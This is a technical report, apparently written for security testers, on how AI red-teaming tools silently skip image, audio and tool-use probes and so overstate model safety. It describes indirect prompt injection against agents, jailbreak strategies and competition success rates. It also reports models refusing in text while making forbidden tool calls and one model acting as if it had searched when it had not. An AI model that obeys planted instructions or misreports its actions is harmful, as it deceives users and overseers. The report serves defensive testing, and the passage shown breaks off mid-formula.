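The garak reference entry for LLaVA, an open model that takes a picture and text together, advises testers to use strict matching because the connection to the model cannot handle text-only prompts. That advice makes sense if loose matching checks only that the connection accepts every type of input the probe needs. A text probe would pass that check, since LLaVA accepts text, and then fail for lack of a picture. Strict matching would have to require that the probe's input types be identical to the connection's, which keeps text probes away from LLaVA and lets FigStep through.

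If that reading is right, a tester who turned on strict matching to get a more rigorous scan of NVMultimodal, the most capable connection in the table, would lose the image and audio probes and every text probe. NVMultimodal declares text, images and audio. FigStep needs only two of these and AudioAchillesHeel needs a different two, so neither probe's list is identical to the connection's.

*Harness (Orchestrator)*, an undated guide to garak's code generated by a program called Code IQ, reproduces a code excerpt in which the harness checks each probe against the model in turn and skips any that don't match. The check comes before the line that launches the attack, so a skipped probe never creates an attempt.

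The guide simplifies the code, so it is better evidence for the order of events than for what garak records. The excerpt contains no message about the mismatch. The full code may well log one, but the report would still contain no attempt.

The same excerpt includes a check that halts the run if the harness receives no probes at all. Like garak's response to an empty selection, this check applies only when a scan would test nothing. A scan that has lost only its image and audio probes continues with the rest.

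### What the outputs record

The garak reporting guide lists three default outputs. The main report is a JSONL file, a text file with one record per line. An HTML page summarises the scores, and a hit log lists the attacks that succeeded. The scanner also prints to the console and writes errors to garak.log.

The main report contains a record for each attempt, with a status of 0, 1 or 2. Each record describes a single prompt that a probe has already prepared, and status 0 means that garak has not sent it to the target. A probe that drops out at selection, loading or the modality check never prepares a prompt, so it has no attempt records, including any with status 0.

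A probe that runs but gets no usable replies leaves much more in the report than one that never runs. The report includes its attempts and a results entry that counts the unusable replies under "nones". If all 50 replies were unusable, the entry would show zero out of zero and 50 nones, and a reader could look for the fault.

| What happened | Console and garak.log | JSONL report |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive probe, not requested | Nothing about the probe | No attempts, no results entry |
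| Probe failed to load (code from early 2025) | Name on the console, reason in the log | No attempts, no results entry |
| Connection did not fit the probe | Possibly a log message | No attempts, no results entry |
| Probe ran, but no reply was usable | Progress bar and results row, perhaps errors in the log | Attempts, and a results entry with 0 scored and a count of nones |

In the report, the first three rows are identical, so a reader who has only that file cannot tell the causes apart.

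The HTML page is the version of the report that a manager is most likely to see. garak arranges it by family or risk category, then by probe, then by detector, with scores at each level. The reporting guide describes no section for probes that did not run. Missing results are even harder to spot if a tester shortens the page by turning off the details for families with a perfect score, which are shown by default. A family without details could then be one where the model resisted every attack or one where no attacks were run.

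The hit log has the same ambiguity in every scan because it lists only successful attacks. It has no entries for a probe that never ran or for one that the target resisted completely.

Under Evron's rules for code scanners, the console message about a failed load does not count as notice, because only the operator sees it. Whether garak.log counts is debatable. The configuration guide calls "the report & log" authoritative, which suggests that users should read both, but the reporting guide leaves the log out of its list of outputs. All runs also share one continuous log file, so a reader would have to find the right scan in it. If the warning contains only the exception, it may not identify the probe.

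garak does have a general caution. A setting in the built-in configuration, on by default, displays a message that the run might not be very thorough. The warning is fair, but it would be the same for a scan that had lost its audio probe and one that had not.

Garak gives a more specific warning for a closely related mistake. Recent versions let testers choose "intents", the harmful behaviours an attack should try to produce, separately from the technique. Only certain probes can use them. If a tester names an intent but selects no probe that can use it, garak prints a warning, according to garak's *command*. The developers evidently saw that a tester might ask for something and not get it. Garak could print a similar warning when a whole modality has dropped out of a scan.

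The treatment is uneven even for intents. If filtering leaves one of these probes with no intents to work on, it sends nothing and the scan continues. garak's *Writing a Probe* calls this a "graceful no-op", meaning a step that harmlessly does nothing. The program does not crash, but people who later read the scores are left with one more probe that tested nothing.

### Why the developers may have left these probes off

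NVIDIA does not explain why these three probes are inactive, but the most obvious possible reason is the time and money needed to run them. In *Writing a Probe*, the maintainers tell contributors that every probe they accept takes users' time and money each time it runs. They give this as a reason to be selective about new probes, but it applies just as well to choosing which probes run by default.

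The Auditor table fits that explanation for text probes. Of the 80 probes that are off by default, 24 are "Full" versions of smaller probes that are on. Three attacks that take a lot of compute to generate, AutoDAN, GCG and TAP, are also off, while versions that reuse stored results are on. So when a text attack needs a lot of compute, the developers tend to keep a lighter version of it in the default scan.

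Garak's developers did not do this for image probes. FigStep already has a small version, which is also inactive, so the number of prompts can't be the whole reason the image probes are inactive.

A likelier reason is that few users could run the image and audio probes anyway. Most of the connections in the table above accept only text, so the harness would discard the probes at the modality check, but only after loading them. If AudioAchillesHeel were active, every user without the two audio packages would see an error at the start of a default scan, even when testing a text-only model. Active image probes might also make people testing text-only models download pictures that garak would never send. Leaving the probes off by default avoids these problems for most users.

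Some contributors may also have made their probes inactive without thinking about it, by copying sample code. A basic probe is active by default, but both sample probes in *Writing a Probe* are set to inactive. There is no evidence that this happened with FigStep or AudioAchillesHeel.

These are reasonable grounds for leaving the probes off by default, but the default does the most harm to testers who could use them. On a text-only connection, the modality check would stop the probes even if they were switched on. The inactive setting changes the result of a scan only when the packages are installed and the connection can carry pictures or sound. Testers with that setup have already connected a multimodal model properly, yet a default scan gives them the same text attacks as everyone else.

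## Do other red-teaming tools skip, stop or warn?

Other tools are more likely than garak to raise an error when an image or audio test cannot run, but only for some faults. Microsoft's PyRIT raises one if an attack declares an input that the target doesn't accept, and Promptfoo raises one if it cannot turn text into speech. Both tools' documentation covers which software packages to install, but not what happens to a scan if one is missing. No error appears if a team never requests image or audio tests.

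PyRIT is an open-source framework for assembling attacks in Python. Promptfoo, also open source, scans AI applications according to a configuration file. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, makes Inspect, a framework for evaluating models. Prisma AIRS, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, and Dreadnode's platform are commercial products.

### Tests that nobody planned

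Promptfoo divides the work of a garak probe between a plugin, which writes the harmful requests, and a strategy, which determines how to deliver them, for example by encoding them or spreading them over a conversation. According to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, a scan uses three strategies by default. One sends the requests unaltered and the other two apply text jailbreaks. Promptfoo also has strategies for images, audio and video, but runs them only if the tester selects them.

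To use the image strategy, a tester has to add it to the configuration file and write a message template with a place for the image, because model providers expect images in different formats. Promptfoo's *Image Jailbreaking* also advises testers to turn off all other strategies when they use this one. In practice, the image test becomes a second scan with its own configuration, and a team could easily run the first scan, read its report and never run the second.

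Some Promptfoo plugins supply their own images, taken from research datasets such as UnsafeBench, VLGuard and VLSU. Testers can check whether a default scan includes any of these plugins by running `promptfoo redteam plugins --default`.

Inspect works from a dataset, so it tests images only if someone has put them in the dataset. UK AISI's *Multimodal* shows how to do this with a file that pairs each picture, recording or video with its text. In Microsoft's examples for PyRIT, the tester likewise writes each attack in code. Testers who build a test themselves are less likely to assume that it included pictures than testers who accept a default scan. As with garak, though, the results don't list attacks that nobody wrote.

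Prisma AIRS sends image or audio attacks only if the user has ticked that type of input, so forgetting to tick one can leave a whole modality untested. Dreadnode's transforms, which alter an attack before the software sends it, act only when the attack includes a file of the right kind, so a tester could add an image transform to a text attack and send the text attack unchanged.

### Missing packages and programs

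Promptfoo's image strategy draws each request as black text on a white background, much like the pictures Derner and Batistič used. It needs the sharp package. The video strategy shows the text on a white background for five seconds. According to Promptfoo's *Video Jailbreaking*, it needs FFmpeg, a separate video-processing program.

Promptfoo gives the installation commands for both but does not document what a scan does without them. The scan could halt, record errors, or continue with the other requested tests. People who follow the quick start in Promptfoo's *Multi-Modal Red Teaming* won't find out, because they install sharp before their first scan, but a colleague who later copies the configuration file to a machine without sharp might.

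In PyRIT, a missing package can affect the scoring instead of the attack. Microsoft's *OpenAI Video Target* explains how to test models that generate video. The video scorer samples frames, ten in one example, and passes them to an image scorer. This requires OpenCV, an image and video library that a standard PyRIT installation does not include. Microsoft doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that most PyRIT users don't test video generators, and leaving OpenCV out spares them a large download.

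PyRIT's documentation does not cover when the tool checks for OpenCV. The timing matters because generating video is slow and costs money. The two attacks in Microsoft's published example took 86 and 74 seconds, including scoring. If PyRIT checks only when the first video arrives, a tester could pay for a batch of videos that the scorer cannot judge. If it checks when the tester sets up the scorer, the test would stop before generating any video.

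### Missing keys, services and downloads

Promptfoo's audio strategy sends each request to the company's servers, which turn it into speech. If the tester has disabled that service or the machine cannot reach it, the strategy throws an error and does not try to make the recording locally, according to Promptfoo's *Audio Jailbreaking*. The tester should therefore get some sign that the audio test failed, but it is unclear whether the error ends the whole scan or just the audio part.

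A single setting turns off Promptfoo's remote generation of attacks, which a company might do to keep details of an unreleased product in-house. Many text attacks can then use a model of the tester's choice, although Promptfoo warns that their quality may drop. Some text plugins, including Promptfoo's bias, medical and financial tests, can't use a substitute model. Neither can audio attacks, so a company that turns off remote generation for privacy could also leave speech untested.

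To use the UnsafeBench images, a tester needs a Hugging Face access token and the approval of the dataset's owner. According to Promptfoo's *UnsafeBench Plugin*, the tester must request this approval and wait for it, so a team could install everything correctly and still lack permission on the day of the scan. Promptfoo's list of plugins that need the token doesn't include VLGuard or VLSU, so a scan might have images from those datasets but not from UnsafeBench.

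If a Promptfoo plugin cannot get its data, the outcome probably depends on the `--strict` option. This option, which is off by default, makes the scan fail if any plugin fails to generate test cases, according to Promptfoo's *Command line*. An ordinary scan can therefore presumably continue without that plugin. But Promptfoo's *Release Notes* for January 2026 include the line "Scans stop early when plugins fail to generate test cases", with no mention of `--strict`. Both descriptions could be true if, for instance, the early stop applies only when every plugin fails. Promptfoo doesn't explain how to reconcile them.

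The `--strict` option may not cover every test. Its description mentions only plugins, such as UnsafeBench, but the image, audio and video conversions are strategies. A strict scan might therefore stop if the Hugging Face token is missing but continue if FFmpeg is missing.

This matters most when no one is watching the scan. Many teams run tests automatically whenever they change a product, and their systems often check only the exit code, a number the program returns when it finishes. Promptfoo returns 100 if the target fails a test or the pass rate falls below a set threshold, and 1 for any other error. Evron accepts an exit status as notice only if it identifies what was missing, which a 1 alone would not do. If Promptfoo doesn't treat a lost plugin as an error, the exit code would be the same as for a full scan.

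A wrong key can also go unnoticed in PyRIT until the tool sends its first request. Creating a target makes no network calls, and the examples in Microsoft's *Target Capabilities* work with an obviously fake key.

Dreadnode's speech targets need a particular version of Python and cloud credentials, so a machine that runs its text tests may not be able to run the speech tests. The software company Red Hat's instructions for testing on server clusters without internet access leave out one test strategy because it needs a download. The person following the instructions knows that the strategy was left out, but people who later see the results may not.

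### Inputs the target does not accept

PyRIT's documentation gives the fullest account of what happens when a test and a target do not match. Every PyRIT target has a configuration listing the input combinations it accepts. For a chat connection to GPT-4o, the list contains text alone, an image alone, and an image with text. Audio isn't listed, although OpenAI has sold a version of GPT-4o that accepts it.

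PyRIT fills in these lists from stored profiles of well-known models. If no profile matches the model's name, it uses the default for that type of connection. The default may include abilities the model lacks, so that PyRIT sends pictures to a text-only model, or omit abilities it has, so that PyRIT blocks picture attacks that would have worked. Testers can replace the default with their own list, and Microsoft suggests doing so for in-house web services and other connections whose abilities depend on how a company has set them up, which would include the customer-service team's.

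An attack or scorer can declare the inputs it needs, and PyRIT then checks whether at least one of the target's input combinations includes them all. With the GPT-4o connection, an attack that needs an image and text would pass, but not one that needs audio and text. This rule avoids the likely problem with garak's strict setting because it lets the target accept more than the attack needs.

Before sending any prompts, PyRIT checks whether the target supports the features the attack needs. If the target doesn't, PyRIT raises an error that lists everything missing. Testers can tell PyRIT to adapt the attack instead if the target lacks support for multi-turn conversations or system prompts. PyRIT has no such workaround for targets that can't take image or audio input.

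The early check works only if the attack declares the inputs it needs. Microsoft supplies a ready-made set of requirements for chat attacks, but it covers only multi-turn conversation and an editable history, not pictures or sound. An image or audio attack that relied on this set alone could start on a text-only target.

In its reference for PyRIT's targets, Microsoft describes a step that checks the conversation against the target's capabilities before sending it, and forbids developers of new targets to override that step. Sending an image to a text-only target should therefore cause an error. The reference does not specify which error, or whether the rest of a batch of attacks would continue.

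How Inspect handles unsupported media is much less clear. UK AISI's guide lists eight providers whose models can take images through the framework. Three of them also offer models that take audio, and only Google's take video. Support varies even within a provider, and gpt-4o-audio-preview is the only OpenAI model listed for audio. The guide does not describe what Inspect does with a recording meant for any other OpenAI model, or how it counts the resulting error.

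Promptfoo's example audio test uses GPT-4.1 as the target, but GPT-4.1 is not on UK AISI's audio list. If that list is complete, a tester who copied the example would send recordings to a model that can't process them. OpenAI's servers would probably reject the request and Promptfoo would record an error, but neither tool's guide covers this case.

Promptfoo documents one case in which it drops tests. Testers can set a maximum length for each message, for example to suit a chat window that accepts only short questions. If a request is too long, Promptfoo has plugins try again, but it discards strategy outputs that exceed the limit. The image strategy turns each picture into a string of characters, usually thousands of them. Promptfoo doesn't specify whether encoded files count toward the limit. If they do, the 280-character limit in Promptfoo's own example would remove every picture from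 the scan.

### Checking what the target really accepts

PyRIT can also test a target's capabilities at run time. It sends a small request for each feature or combination of inputs, waits up to 30 seconds by default, and retries once after a temporary error. It then returns a new list of capabilities, which the tester can compare with the old one before deciding whether to apply it.

By default, the function tries only the combinations that the target already declares. It can reveal that a target declared to accept images rejects them, but not that a target declared as text-only accepts them. To test for undeclared image support, the tester has to name the extra combination and may need to supply a sample file. The default therefore would not reveal the customer-service team's gap.

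Microsoft warns that PyRIT counts a target as supporting system prompts even if the target ignores them, because PyRIT checks only that the request went through. Similarly, if a company gateway stripped the image from a message and forwarded the text, the target would still pass the check for images. The target would then get excellent safety scores on image attacks because the images never arrived.

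The check can also wrongly report that a target does not take images. It counts a feature as supported only if the call succeeds, and a wrong key, an outage or a very slow image service could make the call fail. If the tester applied that result, PyRIT would block image attacks as unsuitable. In NIST's terms, those attacks would be "notapplicable" when they should be "notchecked".

### Attacks that change on the way

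With some faults, a test still runs and produces a score, but for a different attack from the one the tester intended. These faults are harder to notice than an error, and counting completed tests won't reveal them.

PyRIT has an option to openly adapt an attack for a target that can't hold a conversation. It combines the earlier messages and the current question into one message, with a heading above each part. Microsoft's example does this with a three-message exchange about European capitals. Attacks that build up gradually may depend on the model having actually given the earlier answers, so a low score on the combined message is weak evidence about a product that does hold conversations. Adaptation is off by default, so testers are less likely to make this substitution by accident.

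Promptfoo's image and audio tests could change in a way that is harder to notice. The strategies replace the request with an encoded file, and the tester's template determines where that file goes. If the template puts it in an ordinary text field, the model receives a long string of letters and digits instead of an image. The model will most likely reply that it doesn't understand, and a judge will probably count that reply as safe.

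PyRIT's connection for web services has a similar weakness. The tester supplies a sample request containing a placeholder, which PyRIT replaces with each attack. Microsoft warns that the replacement will not work properly if the tester forgets the placeholder. The service could then receive the same harmless request in place of each attack and answer it normally.

A setting's name can also mislead. The language option in Promptfoo's audio strategy changes only the accent, so English text with the language set to French produces English words in a French accent. A report that listed "audio, French" based on this setting would describe a test that never took place.

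Inspect guards against one version of this problem by rejecting error responses when it fetches a picture or recording from a web address, so the response from a dead link should not reach the model as if it were the test image. Inspect also keeps the media in its log by default, so someone can check afterwards what the model received. Testers can turn this off to save space, but the completed log then no longer contains the pictures.

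### Replies that no one could judge

An attack can reach the target intact and still get a misleading score. PyRIT judges the sound in a generated video by transcribing it and running a text scorer on the transcript. If the transcription fails, the audio scorer returns "false", the same result it returns when the video contains no harmful speech.

In Microsoft's harmless example, PyRIT counts a video as a success only if it shows a raccoon dressed as a pirate eating a pastry and someone in it introduces themselves and expresses enjoyment of a croissant. The prompt for one of the two videos did not ask for any praise of the croissant. All three sampled frames met the visual condition, but the raccoon did not praise the croissant, so PyRIT reported that the attack had failed. That verdict was correct under the scoring criteria, but PyRIT would have wrongly reported the same failure if the raccoon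 had praised the croissant too indistinctly for the transcription to work.

In a safety test, this error always makes the target look safer, because it counts a successful attack as a failed one. The "undetermined" status in Microsoft's RAMPART would suit such cases, but the audio scorer returns only true or false.

### Runs that finish only in part

Promptfoo keeps good records of tests that it creates but fails to complete. It marks a test that times out as an error. If the whole run reaches a time limit, it marks every remaining test as an error, including those it never sent. Testers can rerun just the errors, and Promptfoo keeps the original entries until the new attempt succeeds.

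Promptfoo first generates test cases and writes them to a file, then sends them to the target. If a test times out after it is sent, Promptfoo records an error, and a user can find and rerun that test. If a plugin or strategy generates nothing, there is no test case to attach an error to, so the option to rerun errors can't retry the missing tests.

Prisma AIRS reports incomplete runs more prominently. Palo Alto Networks' *Partial Scan Reports* distinguishes scans that are in progress, failed, partially complete and complete. A scan is partially complete if the target answered only some of the attacks, but enough to exceed a threshold set by the user. The user can then read the error logs and decide whether to spend credits on a report. The report is clearly marked as partial and gives the percentage of attacks that got a response. The company's *Error Logs and Partial Scan Reports* lists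 this among the new features of its security platform.

A manager who sees "partial, 70%" will know to ask about the other 30%, and most of the other tools' documentation describes no such warning. But the percentage doesn't show which attacks went unanswered. If audio attacks made up 5% of a scan and none of them got an answer, the response rate could still be 95%. The percentage presumably also counts only attacks included in the scan, so if the user never selected audio and the target answered everything else, the scan would be marked complete.

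### How the tools compare

The table shows what each tool does when an image, audio or video test cannot run. "Unclear" means that the documentation does not make the tool's behavior clear, and the tool may well handle the fault properly.

| Tool | Off by default | Missing package | Missing key or service | Input the target does not accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Image and audio probes are off | Console message, then continues (code from early 2025) | Stops if the target's own key is missing | Skips the probe |
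| PyRIT | Tester writes each attack | Unclear for OpenCV | Unclear; a wrong key shows only at the first request | Error before sending if the attack declares its inputs; otherwise probably an error at sending |
| Promptfoo | Image, audio and video strategies are off | Unclear for sharp and FFmpeg | Audio service: error, but effect on the scan unclear. UnsafeBench token: probably continues unless `--strict` is on | Unclear; discards strategy outputs over a set length |
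| Inspect | Tester supplies the media files | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Prisma AIRS | Off unless the user ticks the input | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; marks scans with missing replies as partial |
| Dreadnode | Unclear | Unclear if the Python version is wrong | Unclear for speech credentials | Unclear; a transform does nothing without a matching file |

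## Why do tool-use probes go unrun?

A tool-use probe tests what a model does when it can act through software, such as by sending an email or paying a refund. It needs more equipment than an image or audio probe. If some of that equipment is missing, the probe may still run, and the model may score well even though it never really faced the attack.

Suppose the customer-service assistant can look up orders and pay refunds. To pay a refund, the model writes a tool call, a structured message that names the tool and gives details such as the order number and amount. The software around the model carries out the call and returns the result to the model. Developers call a system that works this way, often over many steps, an agent. An attacker can directly ask the agent to do something forbidden, or hide instructions in something the agent will read during its normal work, such as a customer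 review. Researchers call the second method indirect prompt injection.

A text probe needs only a prompt, a connection that carries text and a detector that checks the reply. A tool-use probe needs a connection that also carries tool calls, and a set of tools, either real ones or simulations that return made-up results. Tools that run commands or change files need a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the tester's machine. The tester also has to plant data, such as a fake password for the agent to leak, and the detector has to check the agent's actions as well as its words.

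The detector matters because models sometimes refuse a harmful request in text while carrying it out through a tool call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found this in all six models it tested, and counted 219 such cases even with system prompts that stressed safety. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts, reports that the gap between refusals in chat and behaviour with tools reached 66% of the refused requests in some cases. In four of its five models, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker while the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in most of the models, so the tools seem to change behaviour in other ways too.

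### How often attacks on agents succeed

The largest recent evidence comes from public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran with UK AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and several AI developers. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task and gave the attacker one place to hide text. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. A program checked the tool calls and a model judged the reply.

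The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.8% in scenarios with general tools, 3.1% when the agent operated a computer through screenshots, and 2.5% in coding. These rates don't estimate how often real attacks succeed, because the attackers could see the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to cause. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, the competition has returned several times, most recently in August 2026.

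*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier competition with about 1.8 million attack attempts on 22 models. When attackers tried to extract confidential information, hidden instructions (indirect injection) worked 29.8% of the time and direct requests worked 7.8% of the time. A scan that only sends direct requests through a chat box would have missed the more successful method.

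Newer models remain vulnerable. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models, a judge model classified the agent as compromised in 19.6% of attack runs. The rate was 42% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5's resistance made it less useful, as it completed 53% of its tasks under attack and 75% without one.

### What garak's agent_breaker needs

Garak has an agent probe called agent_breaker, but garak's developers have marked it inactive. As with the image and audio probes, a tester has to request it by its full name, `probes.agent_breaker.AgentBreaker`.

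The probe works from a file, agent.yaml, in which the tester describes the agent's purpose and tools. A second model looks for weaknesses in each tool, writes an attack and reads the agent's reply. If the attack fails, the second model writes a better one and starts a new conversation, with up to five attempts per tool.

By default, this attacking model is gpt-oss-120b, which garak reaches through NVIDIA's NIM service. The probe's detector uses the same model and service. A team testing its own product, even one unrelated to NVIDIA, would therefore need a NIM key or have to configure other models for both jobs. Testers easily overlook this second-service key, and garak's reference pages do not explain what happens to the probe without it.

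The detector also judges success from the text of the reply. It could pass an agent that claims to refuse while making the forbidden call, which is the behaviour Cartagena and Teixeira found. It could also fail a model that has no tools and pretends to have used one.

### The tester connects the model without its tools

Testers can easily end up attacking the bare model because it is usually simpler to connect to than the finished product. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building and testing agents, advises testers to attack the real agent. It warns that excessive agency (unauthorized actions) and data exfiltration (leaking private data) "only surface when the tools are present". Yet the short example on the same page creates a customer-support agent with a system prompt and no tools. A tester who copies it and changes only the prompt will test neither risk properly.

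Promptfoo can leave an agent in the same position. According to Promptfoo, its connection to the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, gives the model no tools by default, and the agent can't write to its working folders until the tester adds tools for that. These defaults are sensible because the agent could damage the tester's files.

When a tool-use probe is run on a bare model, the result usually looks like a refusal. If the probe asks the model to refund a stranger's order, the model may truthfully answer that it can't issue refunds, and a judge will probably take that for good behaviour and record a pass. If agent.yaml lists no tools, garak's agent_breaker probe asks the target which ones it has, and a bare model might say none or invent some. The garak reference does not cover either answer. The modality check probably would not stop agent_breaker, since the probe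 uses plain text.

### The machine cannot run the sandbox

Inspect's standard tools for running shell commands, running Python code and editing text all need a sandbox. The model stays outside, and Inspect sends the model's commands into the sandbox, as UK AISI explains. The built-in choice is Docker, which runs software in isolated containers. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, Inspect requires Docker Engine 24.0.6 or later and checks a companion program, Docker Compose, separately. Many companies don't allow staff to install such software on their work laptops.

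This fault is the most likely to show up as an error. Inspect checks the versions it finds, and if a tester sets it to use prebuilt containers and one is missing, it reports an error before any test begins, which is far better than a silent pass. But one easy response is to remove the sandboxed tests and run the rest, and the finished report would then look like one from a team that had never selected them.

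A tester can also move the sandbox to a cloud service. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* describes a package for machines without Docker, but the package requires an account with one of two outside providers, which an employer may also forbid. Inspect's "local" setting needs neither Docker nor an account, but it provides no isolation, so a successful attack could damage the tester's own files.

Even a working sandbox can block an attack. Inspect's automatically generated Docker configuration cuts the container off from the network, so if an agent in the container tries to send a stolen file to an outside address, the request fails. A detector that only checks whether the file arrived would record a pass, even though the agent had complied with the attack. Checking the agent's commands would catch the attempt.

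### The connection cannot carry the calls

Models and providers format tool calls differently, and some models don't support them. A provider that receives a tool list it can't use may reject the request and return an error. The failure is harder to notice when a model writes its call as ordinary text, in a format the harness doesn't recognise. No tool runs, so the detector finds no forbidden action and the test can look like a pass.

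Three of the 13 models in Dziemian and colleagues' competition could not process images, so they could not take part in the eight scenarios that used screenshots. The researchers tested those models on the other 29 of the 37 scenarios and stated this in the results. They also left the computer-use bars for those models out of the chart, so a reader can't mistake the gap for a score of zero.

Testers can also go wrong with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Promptfoo's *MCP Plugin* describes attacks on agents that use the protocol, such as misusing a function or getting the agent to reveal tools it should keep hidden. Promptfoo also has an MCP connection, but *MCP (Model Context Protocol) Provider* explains that it calls the tools directly to test the server that provides them. Testing a model that uses those tools requires a separate integration.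 A tester who used the direct connection by mistake could get a full set of results without any model having made a decision.

### The tool returns nothing useful

An injection test works only if the agent reads the planted text. If a simulated inbox is empty, the agent reports that there are no messages and never encounters the attack. Most judges would see a harmless reply and record a pass.

When a tool can't find a file, Inspect normally passes the error to the model so that the model can try something else, as it would in real use. A tester who forgot to plant a file would therefore get a finished test. Inspect marks the test as an error if the connection to the container breaks. When output exceeds 10 MB, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the end and still report success. Few tests will produce that much text, but in those that do, an instruction planted near the top would be lost.

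Promptfoo has 13 plugins for coding agents, five of them in a "core" collection for a first scan. Its *Coding Agent Plugins* tells testers to use the plugins with a connection that runs a real coding agent. Many of the tests rely on canaries, unique fake secrets that the tester plants and the detector looks for. Promptfoo's *How to Red Team Coding Agents* advises testers to check that any file a prompt mentions exists. Without the file, a test can show that the agent was willing to open it, but Promptfoo treats that as weaker evidence than a recorded action.

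The detector also needs records of what the agent did. An agent may print a canary while running a command but leave it out of its final answer. Promptfoo can catch this if the tester has turned on tracing, which records each command and tool call, or if the connection returns the raw events. If Promptfoo receives only the final answer, it would probably count the same leak as a pass.

Promptfoo is stricter about one kind of missing evidence. A tester can run a separate program outside the agent's workspace to check whether the agent has tampered with the project's tests. If that program's report is missing, Promptfoo marks the probe as failed. This may make the target look worse than it is, but someone will at least investigate.

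The canaries also limit which attacks Promptfoo can send. It automatically excludes strategies that encode or reword a prompt, because they would garble the planted values. These include `jailbreak:composite`, one of Promptfoo's three default strategies. The coding-agent page recommends it in a sample configuration, directly above the sentence that lists it as excluded. The exclusion is reasonable, but a tester who follows the sample will request three jailbreak strategies and apparently get two.

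Recording whether the hostile text reached the model would expose many of these faults. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) does so for 14,560 runs of an agent. The attack fully succeeded in 5.6% of them, and the agent explicitly refused in 68.4%. In another 21.6%, the planted content reached the model but the attack did not meet even the criteria for partial success. Without a record of delivery, a reader couldn't tell those runs from ones in which the agent never saw the attack.

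### The attacking model declines its role

Many tool-use probes rely on a second model to write the attacks, and that model may refuse because of its own safety training. If a harness passed the refusal to the target as if it were an attack, the target would give a harmless answer, which the harness could score as a successful defence.

Strands Agents' *Reading the report* describes a better approach. If the attacking model declines and its earlier messages did not succeed, Strands marks the attack as "errored" and leaves it out of the success rate. It treats a crashed target the same way. The printed report gives the number of excluded attacks, so readers can see when a result is based on only five of six. The results table also marks the errored attack, although the summary for that row can still read "ok" if another attack on the same case ran and failed.

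The data behind the report are easier to misread. Each attack has a `passed` field, which is always true if the attack errored. Strands tells users to read the `state` field instead, but a team whose own release check relied on `passed` would count each refusal by the attacker as a success for the target. Strands' sample code for grouping results prints the share of attacks the agent resisted next to the total number of attacks, but excludes errored attacks when calculating the share. If four of ten attacks errored and the agent resisted three of the other six, the code would print 50% of 10 attacks. Strands labels its red-teaming features experimental, so these details may change.

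The garak reference does not describe what agent_breaker does when its attacking model refuses. A refusal is more likely to disrupt agent_breaker than to disrupt a probe with stored prompts, because agent_breaker depends on that model at every step, from analysing the tools to judging the replies.

### Do simulated tools make these probes expendable?

A tester who can't get a tool-use probe to run might argue that little is lost, since most such probes use simulated tools and agents may behave differently with real ones. Researchers who build the simulations partly agree. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) concedes that its environments can't fully reproduce the ambiguity and unreliable tools of real deployments, and calls for tests in real settings as well. *AgentCanary* (2026) argues that ready-made tool responses hide failures that depend on half-finished tasks or on recovery from errors.

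Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 safety benchmarks. They classed 34 as sandboxed, which they rank as less realistic than the four that run in containers or the one that runs live. They conclude that less realistic benchmarks make agents look safer. Their main example compares unsafe rates of 50% to 86% in a containerized benchmark with a rate of 23.9% in one where a language model imitated the tools. But the two benchmarks used different tasks, and 23.9% was the rate for the safest agent in the simulated one, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of realism.

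The Gray Swan results point the other way, if anything. Attacks succeeded least often in the coding scenarios, which used real code repositories and records of real coding sessions, and most often in the general tool scenarios, which used simulated or prewritten results. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the realistic coding records may resemble the models' safety training. The attacks also differed between scenarios, so this comparison is no less confounded than Li and colleagues'.

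OpenAI researchers have come closest to a direct test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 sessions of employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. They then gave another model a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. When they reran GPT-5.4 with these simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use.

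However, the sessions were ordinary work, not attacks, and outside testers rarely have such detailed records. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with 50 recorded uses of a workplace app and found that simulations built only from the documentation returned generic errors where the real server returned specific ones. A simulator that an outside team writes in an afternoon will probably also be built only from the documentation.

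Predictions can be far off when the test environment differs from the real one. In a separate experiment on ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues tried to predict how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the two environments, though they suspect the software that generated the replies more than the tools.

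None of these studies ran the same injection attacks against simulated and live versions of the same tools, so we don't know how much simulation changes attack success rates. The objection justifies caution about good scores from a simulation, but it is a much weaker reason to skip the probe, because a model that pays a stranger's refund in a simulated shop has shown that it will make the tool call. The customer-service team can't safely run attacks on its real refund system. Without the simulated test, it has only the assistant's written refusals, which are a poor guide to what a model does with tools.

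## How does a missing probe change the reported score?

When a scan's image and audio probes don't run, its attack success rate averages only the attempts that ran. The gap between this rate and the full result depends on how many planned attempts are missing and how often they would have worked.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a tester plans several groups of probes. Let w_g be the share of all planned attempts that belong to group g, and p_g the attack success rate in that group. The rate for the whole plan is the sum of the groups' rates, each multiplied by its share:

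full rate = Σ (w_g × p_g)

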